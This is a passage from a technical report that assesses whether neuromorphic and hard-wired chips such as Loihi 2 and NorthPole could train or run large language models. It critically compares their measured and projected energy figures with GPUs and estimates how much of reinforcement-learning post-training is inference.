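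| None, software only | Imitating Shakespeare | 334,000 | Backpropagation with local Adam | An ordinary processor | Loss of 1.54 | — | GPU: 1.52 | Ukladchikov |

A trillion-weight model is about 2.6 million times the size of the Loihi 2 prototype layer and 6 million times the size of the Los Alamos network.

The gap in training compute is even wider. The Los Alamos network was trained on the standard set of 60,000 images, repeated 60 times. By the rule of 6, that is about $3.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations, more than 13 orders of magnitude short of $10^{26}$.

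The chips' measured energy efficiency is also far below that of a fully used GPU. At 0.65 mJ per image, the first-generation Loihi performed about 0.0015 trillion training operations per joule. The newer Loihi 2 managed about 0.022 trillion in the prototype experiment, based on Hajizada and colleagues' count of its operations. A B200 GPU running at its peak rate performs 4.5 trillion, about 200 times the Loihi 2 figure. The gap would narrow with larger workloads, which would spread the chips' idle power over more operations, and real GPU runs fall short of their peak. Even so, these chips beat GPUs on energy in experiments that used very little of the GPU's capacity, so the results are almost no evidence of an advantage in pretraining.

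### Small updates to a finished model

The developers of these chips intended them for uses other than frontier pretraining. Intel presents Loihi 2's learning features as a way for low-power devices to adapt while in use. Béna and colleagues suggest training a base model on conventional hardware and then adapting it on SpiNNaker 2 as new data arrives. Nesbit and colleagues intend their chip for drones. It makes more than 17,000 updates per second, while a small drone's controls typically need between 100 and 1,000.

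The results are promising for robots that must learn new objects from one example at a time with little power. Loihi 2 does this with far less energy than the Jetson, and its memory could also hold many more weights than anyone has trained on it so far.

Updating a language model in this way is less far-fetched than pretraining one. In fine-tuning, Ma and colleagues added and trained about 790,000 weights, only about twice as many as in the Loihi 2 experiment. But those weights were part of a much larger language model, so the hardware would still have to send errors back through that model or estimate the gradient from many forward passes. Hajizada and colleagues avoided this problem by training only the last layer. The deepest networks that chips have trained by backpropagation in these experiments have one or two hidden layers.

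Training only the last layer also limits what a model can learn. It works when the fixed layers already pick out the features that distinguish a new object from the old ones. Hajizada and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes in the environment may require those features to change too. Similarly, a new last layer could help a language model sort text into new categories, but teaching it a new skill would probably require changing deeper layers. None of these experiments has done that on a chip with a large model.

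## Measurements: models trained on GPUs and run on neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips are much better at running trained models than at training them. Engineers have run a language model with 8 billion parameters on NorthPole and one with 370 million on Loihi 2, whereas the largest on-chip learning experiment adjusted 384,000 weights. When running models, neuromorphic chips usually use less energy than a GPU that serves one user at a time, but probably more than a data-centre GPU that serves many users at once.

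### From a trained model to a running chip

These systems all follow the train-then-deploy pipeline. DeBole and colleagues describe how IBM prepared Granite-3.3-8b-instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for NorthPole:

1. The team started with a finished model, which IBM had trained with 16-bit numbers.
2. They quantised it, which means rounding its numbers to fewer bits. The weights went down to 4 bits, and the activations and the cache of earlier text to 8. This shrank the weights from 16 GB to 4 GB.
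3. They calibrated the rounded model by training it further, so that it could adjust to the rounding. This took two weeks on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs and about 17 billion tokens.
4. They fitted the model to the hardware, with two NorthPole cards for each of its 40 layers and four for the output layer. The 84 cards fill six servers.
5. The cards then ran the model. The weights stay in on-chip memory, and each card passes only a small set of activations to the next.

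After calibration, the rounded model averaged 56.8% on 19 tests, compared with 56.4% for the original, so the rounding had no lasting effect on accuracy. But the calibration was itself a training run, done entirely on GPUs. By the rule of 6, it took about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly twice as many as the conversion of SpikingBrain2.0.

NorthPole works with ordinary numbers. A chip that communicates only by identical spikes needs an extra step to represent a conventional network's activations, which are numbers of different sizes.

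### Conversion through firing rates

The traditional method represents each activation by how often a neuron fires. Take a neuron with no leak and a threshold of 1 that receives an input $a$ between 0 and 1 at every time step. Whenever its voltage reaches the threshold, it fires and its voltage drops by 1. After $T$ steps it has received $aT$ in total and has fired once for each whole unit, so

$$\text{firing rate} = \frac{\lfloor aT \rfloor}{T}, \qquad 0 \le a - \text{firing rate} < \frac{1}{T}$$

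With $a = 0.375$, the neuron fires 3 times in 10 steps, a rate of 0.30. In 100 steps it fires 37 times, a rate of 0.37. The rate approaches $a$ slowly as the number of steps grows. Distinguishing the 256 values of an 8-bit activation takes 255 steps. Deep networks are harder still, because spikes reach the later layers after a delay and at uneven intervals.

The extra steps use up the energy saving. Suppose an addition takes a fifth as much energy as a multiplication plus an addition, and a neuron's activation is 0.2. In $T$ steps the neuron fires $0.2T$ times, and each spike causes one addition at every outgoing connection. A conventional network does one multiplication and one addition per connection. The two use the same energy at 25 steps, and at 100 steps the spiking network uses four times as much. This doesn't count the energy needed to deliver the spikes.

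*Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows the effect in converted versions of GPT-2. The estimated saving in the attention block was 85% for the two smallest models, and 72% and 65% for the larger ones, which needed more time steps. These figures are estimates for an assumed digital circuit, not measurements.

SpikingBrain avoids long time windows by writing each activation in binary, and Loihi 2 can avoid them by sending a whole number in a single graded spike. Graded spikes bring back multiplication, but they make conversion practical.

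### A robot controller on Loihi 2

In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware*, Stewart, Leontie and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator that runs on NVIDIA GPUs, then converted it using graded spikes. Training used an actor network, which chooses the forces and torques, and a critic network, which estimates future reward and helps the actor learn. Only the actor moved to Loihi 2, because a finished controller does not need the critic, the reward or the optimiser.

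The converted network sends changes instead of values. Each neuron remembers the last value $x_{\text{ref}}$ that it communicated and sends a message $s$ only if its new value $x$ differs by more than a threshold $\vartheta$:

$$s[t] = \begin{cases} x[t] - x_{\text{ref}}[t-1] & \text{if } |x[t] - x_{\text{ref}}[t-1]| > \vartheta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The receiver adds up the messages to reconstruct the value. With the team's threshold of 0.1, a value that goes from 0.50 to 0.56 to 0.63 produces a message of 0.50, then nothing, then 0.13. A robot's situation changes little from one moment to the next, so many neurons send no message.

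Loihi 2 used 0.013 joules per decision, compared with 0.217 on an NVIDIA Quadro RTX 8000, a workstation GPU, and was slightly faster. But the robot flew less accurately with Loihi 2. On random manoeuvres it ended 0.40 metres from its target on average, compared with 0.06 metres with the GPU. In a simple half-metre undocking move, it missed by 0.20 metres instead of 0.02. The team suspects that errors from the rounding and the spike coding accumulated.

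The GPU is also a weak baseline for energy use. The actor has only about 5,200 weights, so it leaves nearly all of the workstation GPU unused, and the team chose a GPU because the simulator requires one. An earlier version of the controller ran on an ordinary embedded processor aboard the space station. That processor would have been a better baseline, but the experiment doesn't show how much energy Loihi 2 would save compared with it.

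### A language model on Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* reports the main language-model experiment on a spiking chip. The model has 370 million parameters. Every weight in its large matrices is −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a shared scale, so the chip can add or subtract each input instead of multiplying it. About 35% of these weights are zero, and the chip can skip them.

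The model also replaces attention with a recurrent unit. At each token, a neuron mixes its previous state $h_{t-1}$ with a new candidate value $c_t$:

$$h_t = f_t\, h_{t-1} + (1 - f_t)\, c_t$$

Here $f_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the neuron keeps. Each neuron needs only its own previous state, which its core can store. The work per token therefore stays the same as the text gets longer, whereas a Transformer has to read a cache that keeps growing.

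The team rounded the remaining weights to 8 bits and the activations to 16. In simulation, this left the average score on six tests unchanged at about 40%. With 8-bit activations, the average fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

They then put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own Loihi 2 chip. The system generated 41.5 tokens per second, using 405 millijoules (mJ) per token. On NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, two Transformers of similar size generated 13 to 15 tokens per second, using 719 to 1,200 mJ per token. The paper summarises this as up to three times the throughput and half the energy.

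Loihi 2's advantage in reading a prompt was smaller than the factor of two stated in the paper. Loihi 2 processed 6,632 tokens per second at 3.7 mJ per token. The Jetson, running Alibaba's Qwen model at a length of 8,000 tokens, processed 3,861 tokens per second at 4.4 mJ per token.

The comparison favours Loihi 2 in two ways. First, the Jetson ran its models with 16-bit numbers, and rounding their weights, as on Loihi 2, would have reduced the data it had to fetch. Second, the Qwen model is much more capable, averaging 51% on the same tests, nearly three times as far above guessing as the model on Loihi 2. The team attributes this gap largely to better training, so a better-trained model might run on Loihi 2 as efficiently as the one tested, but nobody has shown that yet.

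### What the team measured and what they extrapolated

The 405 mJ figure comes from power measurements on a system running all 24 blocks. It leaves out the layers that turn tokens into activations and back. The output layer alone would need about seven more chips.

The same paper also gives a much lower estimate of 59 mJ per token, at 71.3 tokens per second. The team ran one block on one chip and multiplied its running time by 24. They estimated power by adding the idle power of 24 chips to the active power of one, because only one chip works at a time when the model generates text for a single user. The estimate ignores communication between chips. The real system was 1.7 times slower and drew about 17 watts instead of 4, so it used seven times as much energy per token. The team expects further optimisation to close the gap.

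Later papers report better numbers, but without new measurements of a complete system. *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives 70.8 mJ per token for the same model, a tenth of the Jetson's energy. That figure is the one-chip estimate adjusted to allow for a 20% slowdown from communication, and it is inconsistent with the measured 405 mJ.

Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, start from the 24-chip measurement. They trained the model further so that small activations become exactly zero, which lets the chip skip about 80% of the operations in its main layers. They then project the new speed as

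$$f_{\text{sparse}} = f_{\text{dense}} \times \frac{1}{0.8 + 0.2\,\rho} \times \frac{1}{r}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of messages between chips that remain and $r$ the share of operations that remain. With $\rho = 0.67$ and $r = 0.20$, the model would run 5.4 times as fast, at 224 tokens per second and 75 mJ per token. This assumes that running time falls exactly in proportion to the skipped operations. The sparser model also lost about a fifth of its margin over guessing on four tests.

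The most striking claim is a projected 37 times the throughput of an edge GPU, the Jetson, but it applies to reading a prompt of only 500 tokens, where the Jetson does badly. The same projection gives a sixfold advantage at 8,000 tokens.

| Hardware and model, one user | Tokens per second | Energy per generated token | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 24 chips, 370 million parameters | 41.5 | 405 mJ | Measured, without input and output layers | *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* |
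| Same model | 71.3 | 59 mJ | Extrapolated from one chip | *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* |
| Same model | 59.4 | 70.8 mJ | One-chip estimate with a 20% slowdown | Zhu and colleagues |
| Sparser version | 224 | 75 mJ | Projected from the 24-chip measurement | Richter and colleagues |
| Jetson, Transformers of 400 and 500 million parameters | 13–15 | 719–1,200 mJ | Measured | *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* |
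| H100, same model as Loihi 2 | 13–14 | About 10,000 mJ | Measured | *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* |

The one-chip estimate and the measurement differed by a factor of seven, which is a reason to distrust energy figures based on even less evidence. Many papers on spiking models, for example, estimate energy from operation counts, which usually leave out idle power and communication.

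Loihi 2 also fell far short of Intel's headline efficiency. A model with 370 million parameters needs about 0.74 billion operations per token, so 405 mJ per token works out to 1.8 billion operations per joule. Intel measured 15 trillion per joule with an artificial test network on Hala Point, about 8,000 times as many. Much of the shortfall arises because 23 of the 24 chips are idle. When the system reads a prompt, all the chips work on different tokens at once, and efficiency rises to 200 billion operations per joule.

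### Language models on NorthPole

IBM ran larger models for many users at once. Dharmendra Modha of IBM (dmodha, 2024) announced in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* that one server running a 3-billion-parameter model generated 28,356 tokens per second, with less than a millisecond between a user's tokens. DeBole and colleagues add that the server's 16 cards drew 672 watts, which is 24 mJ per token for the cards alone.

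According to the announcement, NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as one GPU and had 46.9 times lower latency than another. The energy comparison uses settings chosen for low latency, where a GPU can't collect many requests into a batch and wastes most of its capacity, so the 72.7-fold figure is not a saving over a GPU at its most efficient. The latency comparison uses settings chosen for energy efficiency, where a GPU processes large batches and each user waits longer.

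In a more demanding test, the 84 cards ran the 8-billion-parameter Granite model for 28 users, with up to 2,048 tokens of text each. Each user received a token every 2.8 milliseconds, and total output was 10,341 tokens per second. The six servers drew 10.0 kilowatts, including their processors and fans, so each generated token took about 0.97 joules. Per parameter, that is roughly a ninth of the energy Loihi 2 used per token in its 24-chip experiment.

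The larger model is still much less efficient than the 3-billion-parameter model on NorthPole. If the single server drew as much power as each of the six, the smaller model would use about 0.06 joules per token. That is a sixteenth of what the larger model uses, while the smaller model is a little over a third of its size.

Part of the reason is that the cards work like an assembly line. Each user can have only one token on the line at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. Twenty-eight users can keep 16 cards busy, but the larger model has about 81 stages, so nearly two-thirds of the stages are idle at any moment. More users would fill the line, but the on-chip memory has no room for their caches.

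### Single requests and large batches

Energy comparisons disagree mainly because the number of users differs. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues measured H100 and H200 GPUs in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026). They split the energy of a request into a fixed part, for reading the prompt and setting up generation, and an additional amount for each step. Batching spreads the fixed energy over more tokens. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) explains energy per token by the bytes the hardware reads and the time it takes, and notes that batch size and text length affect this work differently.

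A simple formula shows the difference. If the weights take up $W$ bytes, each user's cache takes up $K$ bytes and the batch contains $B$ users, the hardware reads about

$$\frac{W}{B} + K \quad \text{bytes per token}$$

By Patel and Singh's figures, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has 16 GB of weights and a cache of 0.54 GB for 4,000 tokens of text. Batching 64 users together instead of serving one reduces the bytes read per token 21-fold. At 128,000 tokens the cache is 17.2 GB, and the same batching cuts them by less than half. Batching therefore removes most of neuromorphic hardware's advantage for short texts but much less of it for long ones.

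In the Loihi 2 experiment, the load determined whether Loihi 2 or the H100 used less energy to run the same 370-million-parameter model. When generating text for one user, the H100 used about 10 joules per token, 25 times as much as Loihi 2. When reading a 16,000-token prompt, it used 0.9 mJ per token, a quarter of Loihi 2's 3.7 mJ.

Most of the time measured in the first result was wasted. The model's weights occupy 0.74 GB at 16 bits, and a GPU with several terabytes per second of memory bandwidth can read them in well under a millisecond. Yet each token took 75 milliseconds, probably because the software launched many tiny calculations one after another. The second result is a better guide to performance in a busy data centre. The model keeps only a small state of fixed size for each user, so generating tokens for thousands of users at once would involve much the same arithmetic as reading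 thousands of tokens of one prompt.

*A Diagonal State Space Model on Loihi 2* reports the same reversal against an edge GPU, the Jetson Orin Nano, in classifying images presented as a sequence. Loihi 2 used a thousandth of the Jetson's energy when processing one element at a time, but the Jetson did better when it could process data in batches.

For NorthPole, a rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose one of NVIDIA's current Rubin GPUs serves 100 users of an 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights and 2,000 tokens of text each. Each step reads about 8 GB of weights and 27 GB of caches, which takes 1.8 milliseconds at the GPU's peak bandwidth of about 19 terabytes per second. The GPU's share of the whole site's power is 2.5 kilowatts, so it would use about 0.05 joules per token. A real system would be slower, but even at a quarter of that speed it would use about a fifth of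 NorthPole's energy per token. NorthPole is made on an older 12-nanometre process, so a modern version would do better. It would also keep a latency advantage over a GPU at this reduced speed.

Idle power can distort comparisons at low load too. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports a hybrid spiking language model that generated 232 tokens per second on hardware drawing 23.3 watts, or 0.1 joules per token. The difference between active and idle power was too small to measure reliably. Most of the energy therefore went into keeping the hardware on, and the result shows little about how much energy the spiking saved.

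### Memory, attention and long texts

Patel and Singh concluded in August 2026 that no current neuromorphic chip can run a frontier-scale language model. They expect the chips to run small or distilled models on edge devices in the near term. The company BrainChip is aiming for about 1.2 billion parameters on a single device.

The judgement is right about single chips, but systems with many chips could hold larger models. DeBole and colleagues worked out how to fit OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, with 120 billion parameters, onto 440 NorthPole cards in two racks, though they give no speed or energy measurements. At the same number of parameters per card, a trillion-parameter model would need about 3,700 cards in 13 racks and draw around 400 kilowatts, which a data centre could supply. The obstacle is cost, since two Rubin GPUs have enough memory for the same trillion parameters at 4 bits.

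Long texts are a harder problem. For each token of text, a Transformer's cache stores a set of numbers called keys and values in every layer. With $L$ layers, $h$ key-value heads of size $d$ and $n$ tokens, at 16 bits it takes up

$$2 \times L \times h \times d \times n \times 2 \ \text{bytes}$$

The first 2 is for keys and values, and the last is the number of bytes per value. NorthPole keeps this cache on the chip with the weights. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the text length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, they had to cut the users from 28 to 14. In both cases the 84 cards held about 57,000 tokens in total. A single user with 128,000 tokens, a common limit for language models, would not fit.

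Frontier models often work on long documents and long chains of reasoning, so the room needed for the cache limits what NorthPole could do even with enough cards to hold the weights. According to the bytes-per-token formula, batching helps GPUs little on long texts, so hardware that avoids fetching data could have an advantage there, but only if it has room for the cache.

Attention is also awkward for chips that compute where the weights are stored. In most of a Transformer, new activations are multiplied by fixed weights, which can stay in place. But in attention, a new token's query is multiplied by the keys of all earlier tokens, which are also activations, and the chip has to store another key for each new token. Digital memory such as NorthPole's can handle this. Analogue memory cells wear out with repeated writing, so they suit fixed weights much better than a cache that keeps changing.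 The total arithmetic for attention also grows with the square of the text length.

Model designers are shrinking the key-value cache. Patel and Singh describe several forms of attention that share or compress keys and values. The one in DeepSeek's recent models makes the cache about ten times smaller than in standard attention. GPUs also benefit, but the reduction could allow the cache to fit on a neuromorphic chip when it otherwise wouldn't.

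The recurrent model on Loihi 2 doesn't use a cache. Its state is 24 sets of 1,024 numbers, about 49 KB at 16 bits, however long the text is. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 caches more than that for a single token. But a state this small can't preserve every detail of a long document, and SpikingBrain's scores fell when its designers replaced much of its attention with less demanding kinds.

### Weights fixed at manufacture

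The most extreme way to keep weights beside the arithmetic is to build them permanently into the chip. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this now makes sense because one general model can serve many purposes. A manufacturer could produce a new chip for each new model, about once a year. Without circuits for rewriting weights, the chip could hold more weights in the same area and use less energy.

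One of the first such products is HC1, a chip from the startup Taalas with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 hard-wired into it. Wright and colleagues put its speed at around 10,000 tokens per second for each user, about ten times that of a GPU, at roughly a tenth of the power. As with NorthPole, speed for one user doesn't measure efficiency at full load, where a GPU shares its power among many users.

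Another design, the Hardwired-Neurons LPU, would encode the weights in the routing of a chip's metal wires. Its designers predict about 1,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs, but they have only proposed the chip. Wright and colleagues would go further and let a physical material do most of the computation. In their main example, light passes through a block of glass whose internal structure represents the weights. They support this with rough calculations and have not demonstrated it with a working language model.

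HC1's weights are fixed, so it never has to fetch them, but it still has to store and read a cache of the keys and values for the text so far. Wright and colleagues note that read-only weights therefore solve only part of the problem, and they hope physical systems could eventually handle attention as well.

A chip of this kind can run a large model but can't train one, because its weights are fixed. Programmable circuits beside the fixed network could adapt it to particular tasks, but any larger improvement requires training a new model on other hardware and manufacturing new chips. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence also limits how far their idea can go, because nobody would adopt hardware for models with $10^{15}$ parameters if training such models were infeasible.

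## Industry practice: inference inside training runs, and inference chips that later trained

A chip that can only run models could still do much of the work in a modern training run. It could generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, synthetic training data, or answers for a smaller model to imitate. The restriction to inference also need not be permanent, since Google and Amazon both built chips for inference before they built chips for training.

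### How much of a training run is inference

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model generates each rollout once and trains on it once. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter per token for generation and 6 for training, which makes inference a quarter of the total. Some methods also run every rollout through a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the model, to keep the new one from drifting too far from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one more forward pass for this. Generation and the reference model then make up 40% of the operations.

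Measured shares are higher because developers throw away many rollouts. GRPO, for example, judges each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. If they all get the same reward, the trainer has nothing to learn from them and drops the group, but the model has already generated it. If the generating chips process $k$ tokens for every token that the trainer learns from, generation's share of the operations is

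$$\frac{2k}{2k+6} = \frac{k}{k+3}$$

The share is 25% when $k$ is 1 and reaches 80% when $k$ is 12.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report a similar ratio in *INTELLECT-2*. When they used reinforcement learning to improve a 32-billion-parameter model at mathematics and coding, generation took 4 to 4.5 times as many operations as training. They expect the ratio to rise because harder problems yield fewer rollouts worth learning from. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that generation took 89% of the operations in a run that trained an 8.2-billion-parameter agent, or about 24 tokens for each token learned from. This count includes both the text the agent read and the text it wrote over many turns.

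Systems papers more often measure time, and generation's share of that time is partly GPUs waiting for others to finish. *History Rhymes* (2025) describes training in which no update can start until the longest answer is complete. The first GPU to finish its answers sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generation took 70% to over 90% of the time for each training step. The paper's own figures are lower, mainly because the generated answers were shorter. In *PEARL* (2026), generation took 82% of the time even though it had four times as many GPUs as training.

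GPUs also do less arithmetic per second when generating output than when training. Epoch AI assumes they reach 15–35% of their peak rate in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. If generation made up 80% of the operations and ran at half the rate of training, it would take 89% of the chip time.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, provides the closest figure to a share of cost. The developers used two to three times as many GPUs for generation as for training. If every GPU costs the same per hour, generation accounted for 67–75% of GPU spending in that stage.

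| Source | Workload | Generation's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* | Every rollout used once | 25% | Operations, by formula |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | Mathematics and coding, 32 billion parameters | 80–82% | Operations |
| *Divergent Paths* | Agent, 8.2 billion parameters | 89% | Operations |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% (code), 91% (mathematics) | Time |
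| *History Rhymes* | Limit of 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% | Time |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production-style requests | 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning | Time |
| *PEARL* | Coding agent, 8 billion parameters | 82% | Time, with four times as many GPUs |
| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* | Coding agents | 67–75% | GPUs |

Generating synthetic data adds more inference. An open teacher model generated about 30% of the text used to fine-tune the Laguna models, and much of the rest was also synthetic. The share of operations spent on inference depends on the sizes of the teacher and student models. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model generating examples for one with 8 billion. By the usual rules, generation takes 140 billion operations per token and training takes 48 billion, so inference accounts for 74% of the total if the student trains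 on each example once. With three passes through the data, inference's share falls to 49%.

All these shares refer to one stage of training, and pretraining itself contains almost no generation. Developers rarely publish how they divide compute across a whole run. Cursor, which makes coding tools, is an exception. It built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and says that 85% of the total compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Cursor doesn't separate the two, so generation used less than 85% of the total. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

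### What would stay on GPUs

If a fraction $f$ of a run's $C$ operations moves to other chips, the GPUs still have to perform

$$C_{\text{GPU}} = (1-f)\,C$$

Grok 4's training run took an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If 80% of them moved to other chips ($f = 0.8$), $10^{26}$ would remain on GPUs. The number of GPUs needed to finish in a given time would fall at most fivefold, however good the other chips are. The remaining GPUs would also still need all the memory for training, which is 16 TB for a trillion weights. The next section covers whether legal thresholds count the operations that moved.

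Here $f$ is a share of the whole run. If reinforcement learning makes up a fraction $r$ of the run and generation makes up a fraction $g$ of that stage, then $f = rg$. With $r = 0.5$ and $g = 0.8$, $f$ is 0.4, and $3 \times 10^{26}$ of the same run's operations stay on GPUs. Even with the 89% generation share in *Divergent Paths*, reinforcement learning would have to make up 90% of the run for $f$ to reach 0.8. If everything Cursor counts in its 85% were reinforcement learning with that generation share, $f$ would be 0.76.

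The energy saving has a similar limit. If the other chips used a tenth of the energy per operation, moving 80% of the operations to them would cut total energy use to 28% of its former level, and moving 40% would cut it to 64%. The real saving could be somewhat larger, since GPUs are less efficient at generation than at training.

### Generation on separate machines

Developers already split the work in this way. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), one set of GPUs generates rollouts while another trains. The generating set may use slightly old weights, so neither has to wait for the other. Jaghouar and colleagues collected rollouts from contributors' varied machines around the world, while a central cluster did the training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating rollouts for Cursor's earlier model on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the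 training cluster. The generating clusters downloaded each new set of weights from ordinary cloud storage.

The two kinds of work also favour different chips. *RollArt* (2025) describes training on NVIDIA's H800, which has a high arithmetic rate, and generation on the H20, which suits work limited by memory bandwidth. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives prices that show why cheaper chips can compete for generation. An H800 costs \$2.00 an hour and reads 3,350 GB per second from memory. A BI-V150, a much slower GPU, costs \$0.22 an hour and reads 800 GB per second. Per dollar, the BI-V150 provides 2.2 times as much memory bandwidth but 12% less arithmetic.

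Li and colleagues also ran generation on a non-GPU accelerator, so in principle a neuromorphic chip could be added. The chip would have to do three things that ordinary inference doesn't require, at least not all at once.

**It has to hold the current model and long texts.** The Laguna models worked on texts of up to 131,072 tokens, and the cache took up most of the memory on the generating GPUs. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the 84 NorthPole cards described earlier have room for about 57,000 tokens of cache, less than half of a text that long. Jaghouar and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer and collected 4,096 answers per round. The NorthPole cards could hold only one answer of that length at a time.

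**It has to accept new weights often.** The Laguna trainer sent them after every second update, and Cursor's after every update. Jaghouar and colleagues needed 14 minutes to send 62 GB to all their contributors, but most of that data was probably redundant. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of 16-bit weights changed between successive versions of a model. Cursor sent only the differences, which reduced each transfer for a trillion-parameter model to a few gigabytes.

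At that rate, the average weight would change about 20 times in 1,000 updates, far fewer than the trillions of adjustments that wear out analogue memory when the training itself runs on it. But because the weights still change, a chip with weights fixed at manufacture could not be used.

**It has to match the trainer's numbers closely.** The trainer assumes that the rollouts came from the model it is updating. If rounding makes the generating chip's probabilities slightly different, they came from a slightly different model, and the gradient is biased, as *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) explains. The usual correction weights each token by

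$$\rho_t = \frac{\text{probability of the token on the trainer}}{\text{probability of the token on the generating chip}}$$

Suppose the chip gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.55. The chip chose this token too rarely, so the trainer multiplies its contribution by 1.1. Small differences compound over a long answer. If they are random and typically about 1% per token, the product of the ratios over 10,000 tokens is typically off by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. Developers therefore usually correct each token separately and cap the largest ratios, which limits the noise but leaves some bias.

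How close the match has to be is not settled. *FP8-RL* (2026) warns that a mismatch can make training unstable or collapse. Cursor found that a faster, less exact form of division in its 4-bit arithmetic made training diverge after roughly a hundred updates, although the same shortcut was harmless in its 8-bit arithmetic. When the Laguna developers rounded the generating GPUs' weights to 8 bits, the mismatch grew but there was no measurable loss of stability. They still used 16-bit weights for the final runs because they didn't know what effect the mismatch would have over many days. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the part of the mismatch due to arithmetic stays roughly constant during training, so a correction that works at the start may keep working.

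The safest solution is to use the same arithmetic for generation and training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using one 8-bit format for both. Cursor designed the trainer's forward pass to imitate the 4-bit arithmetic of its generating chips and kept 8 bits for the backward pass. Its model is a mixture of experts, in which a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert. Cursor therefore passes the expert choices made during generation to the trainer, which reuses them.

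### Which neuromorphic designs could generate rollouts

NorthPole is the best candidate. It runs ordinary Transformers, its memory is rewritable, and its arithmetic is digital, so a GPU could simulate it as Cursor's trainer simulates 4-bit chips. IBM's two-week calibration after rounding to 4 bits is far too slow to repeat at every update. A developer would have to skip it or use 8-bit weights, which take about twice as much memory. The 4-bit weights would also lag behind the trainer's precise copy, changing only after enough small updates had accumulated there.

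It is less clear why a developer would use NorthPole for this. Generating rollouts is mostly bulk work, for which a GPU probably uses less energy per token. NorthPole's speed on individual texts would help with the few very long answers that hold up a round. Li and colleagues assign these answers to separate, lightly loaded machines. But the longest answers also need the most cache, and NorthPole has very little room for it.

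Loihi 2 is also digital, but its 370-million-parameter language model has a recurrent design chosen to suit the chip. Converting a frontier Transformer to such a design would produce a different model, whose rollouts could hardly count as the original's. The whole SpiNNaker 2 machine has about 70 TB of attached memory, enough for a trillion-weight model, but that memory is outside the chips, so the machine would have to fetch weights from it much as a GPU does.

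Analogue chips are the hardest to match to the trainer because of noise and variation in their cells. The chip could output the probability it gave each token, letting the trainer correct for the difference on average. The noise would still make the ratio between the trainer's and the chip's probabilities vary, which would slow learning.

Generating synthetic data is much easier. The teacher model doesn't change, so the chip needs no new weights, and the student model learns to predict the text without using the probabilities the teacher assigned to it. Even a chip with a model permanently built in could do this. The three demands above therefore apply only to reinforcement learning, and the first use of a neuromorphic chip in training runs would probably be to generate synthetic data.

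### Google: from running models to training them

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) entered service around 2015 and only ran models. Google explains in *Build and train machine learning models on our new Google Cloud TPUs* that those models "still had to be trained separately". The second version, TPUv2, trained models from about 2017.

In *Google's Training Chips Revealed*, Norrie, Patil and colleagues (2020) describe the second chip as a series of changes to the first. The engineers kept the central matrix-multiplication unit and rebuilt most of what surrounded it. The table lists each change and what the same change would mean for a neuromorphic chip.

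| What training needs | What Google changed | The same change on a neuromorphic chip |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers with a wider range | 16-bit floating-point multiplication with 32-bit sums, in place of 8-bit integers | Feasible on digital chips, but it takes up scarce memory; hard for analogue cells |
| Room for intermediate results | Faster attached memory, 4 TB across 256 chips | Weights would no longer all sit beside the arithmetic |
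| New kinds of calculation | A general-purpose unit in place of fixed circuits, and a unit that transposes matrices | SpiNNaker 2 already has programmable processors; NorthPole would need major changes |
| Many chips working as one | Four links per chip, each carrying about 500 gigabits per second | Feasible, and necessary at a much larger number of chips |

The links between chips mattered because a single TPUv2 would have taken 60 to 400 days to train one of Google's production models. On 1,024 TPUv3 chips, three of six production workloads ran at 99% of the ideal speed-up.

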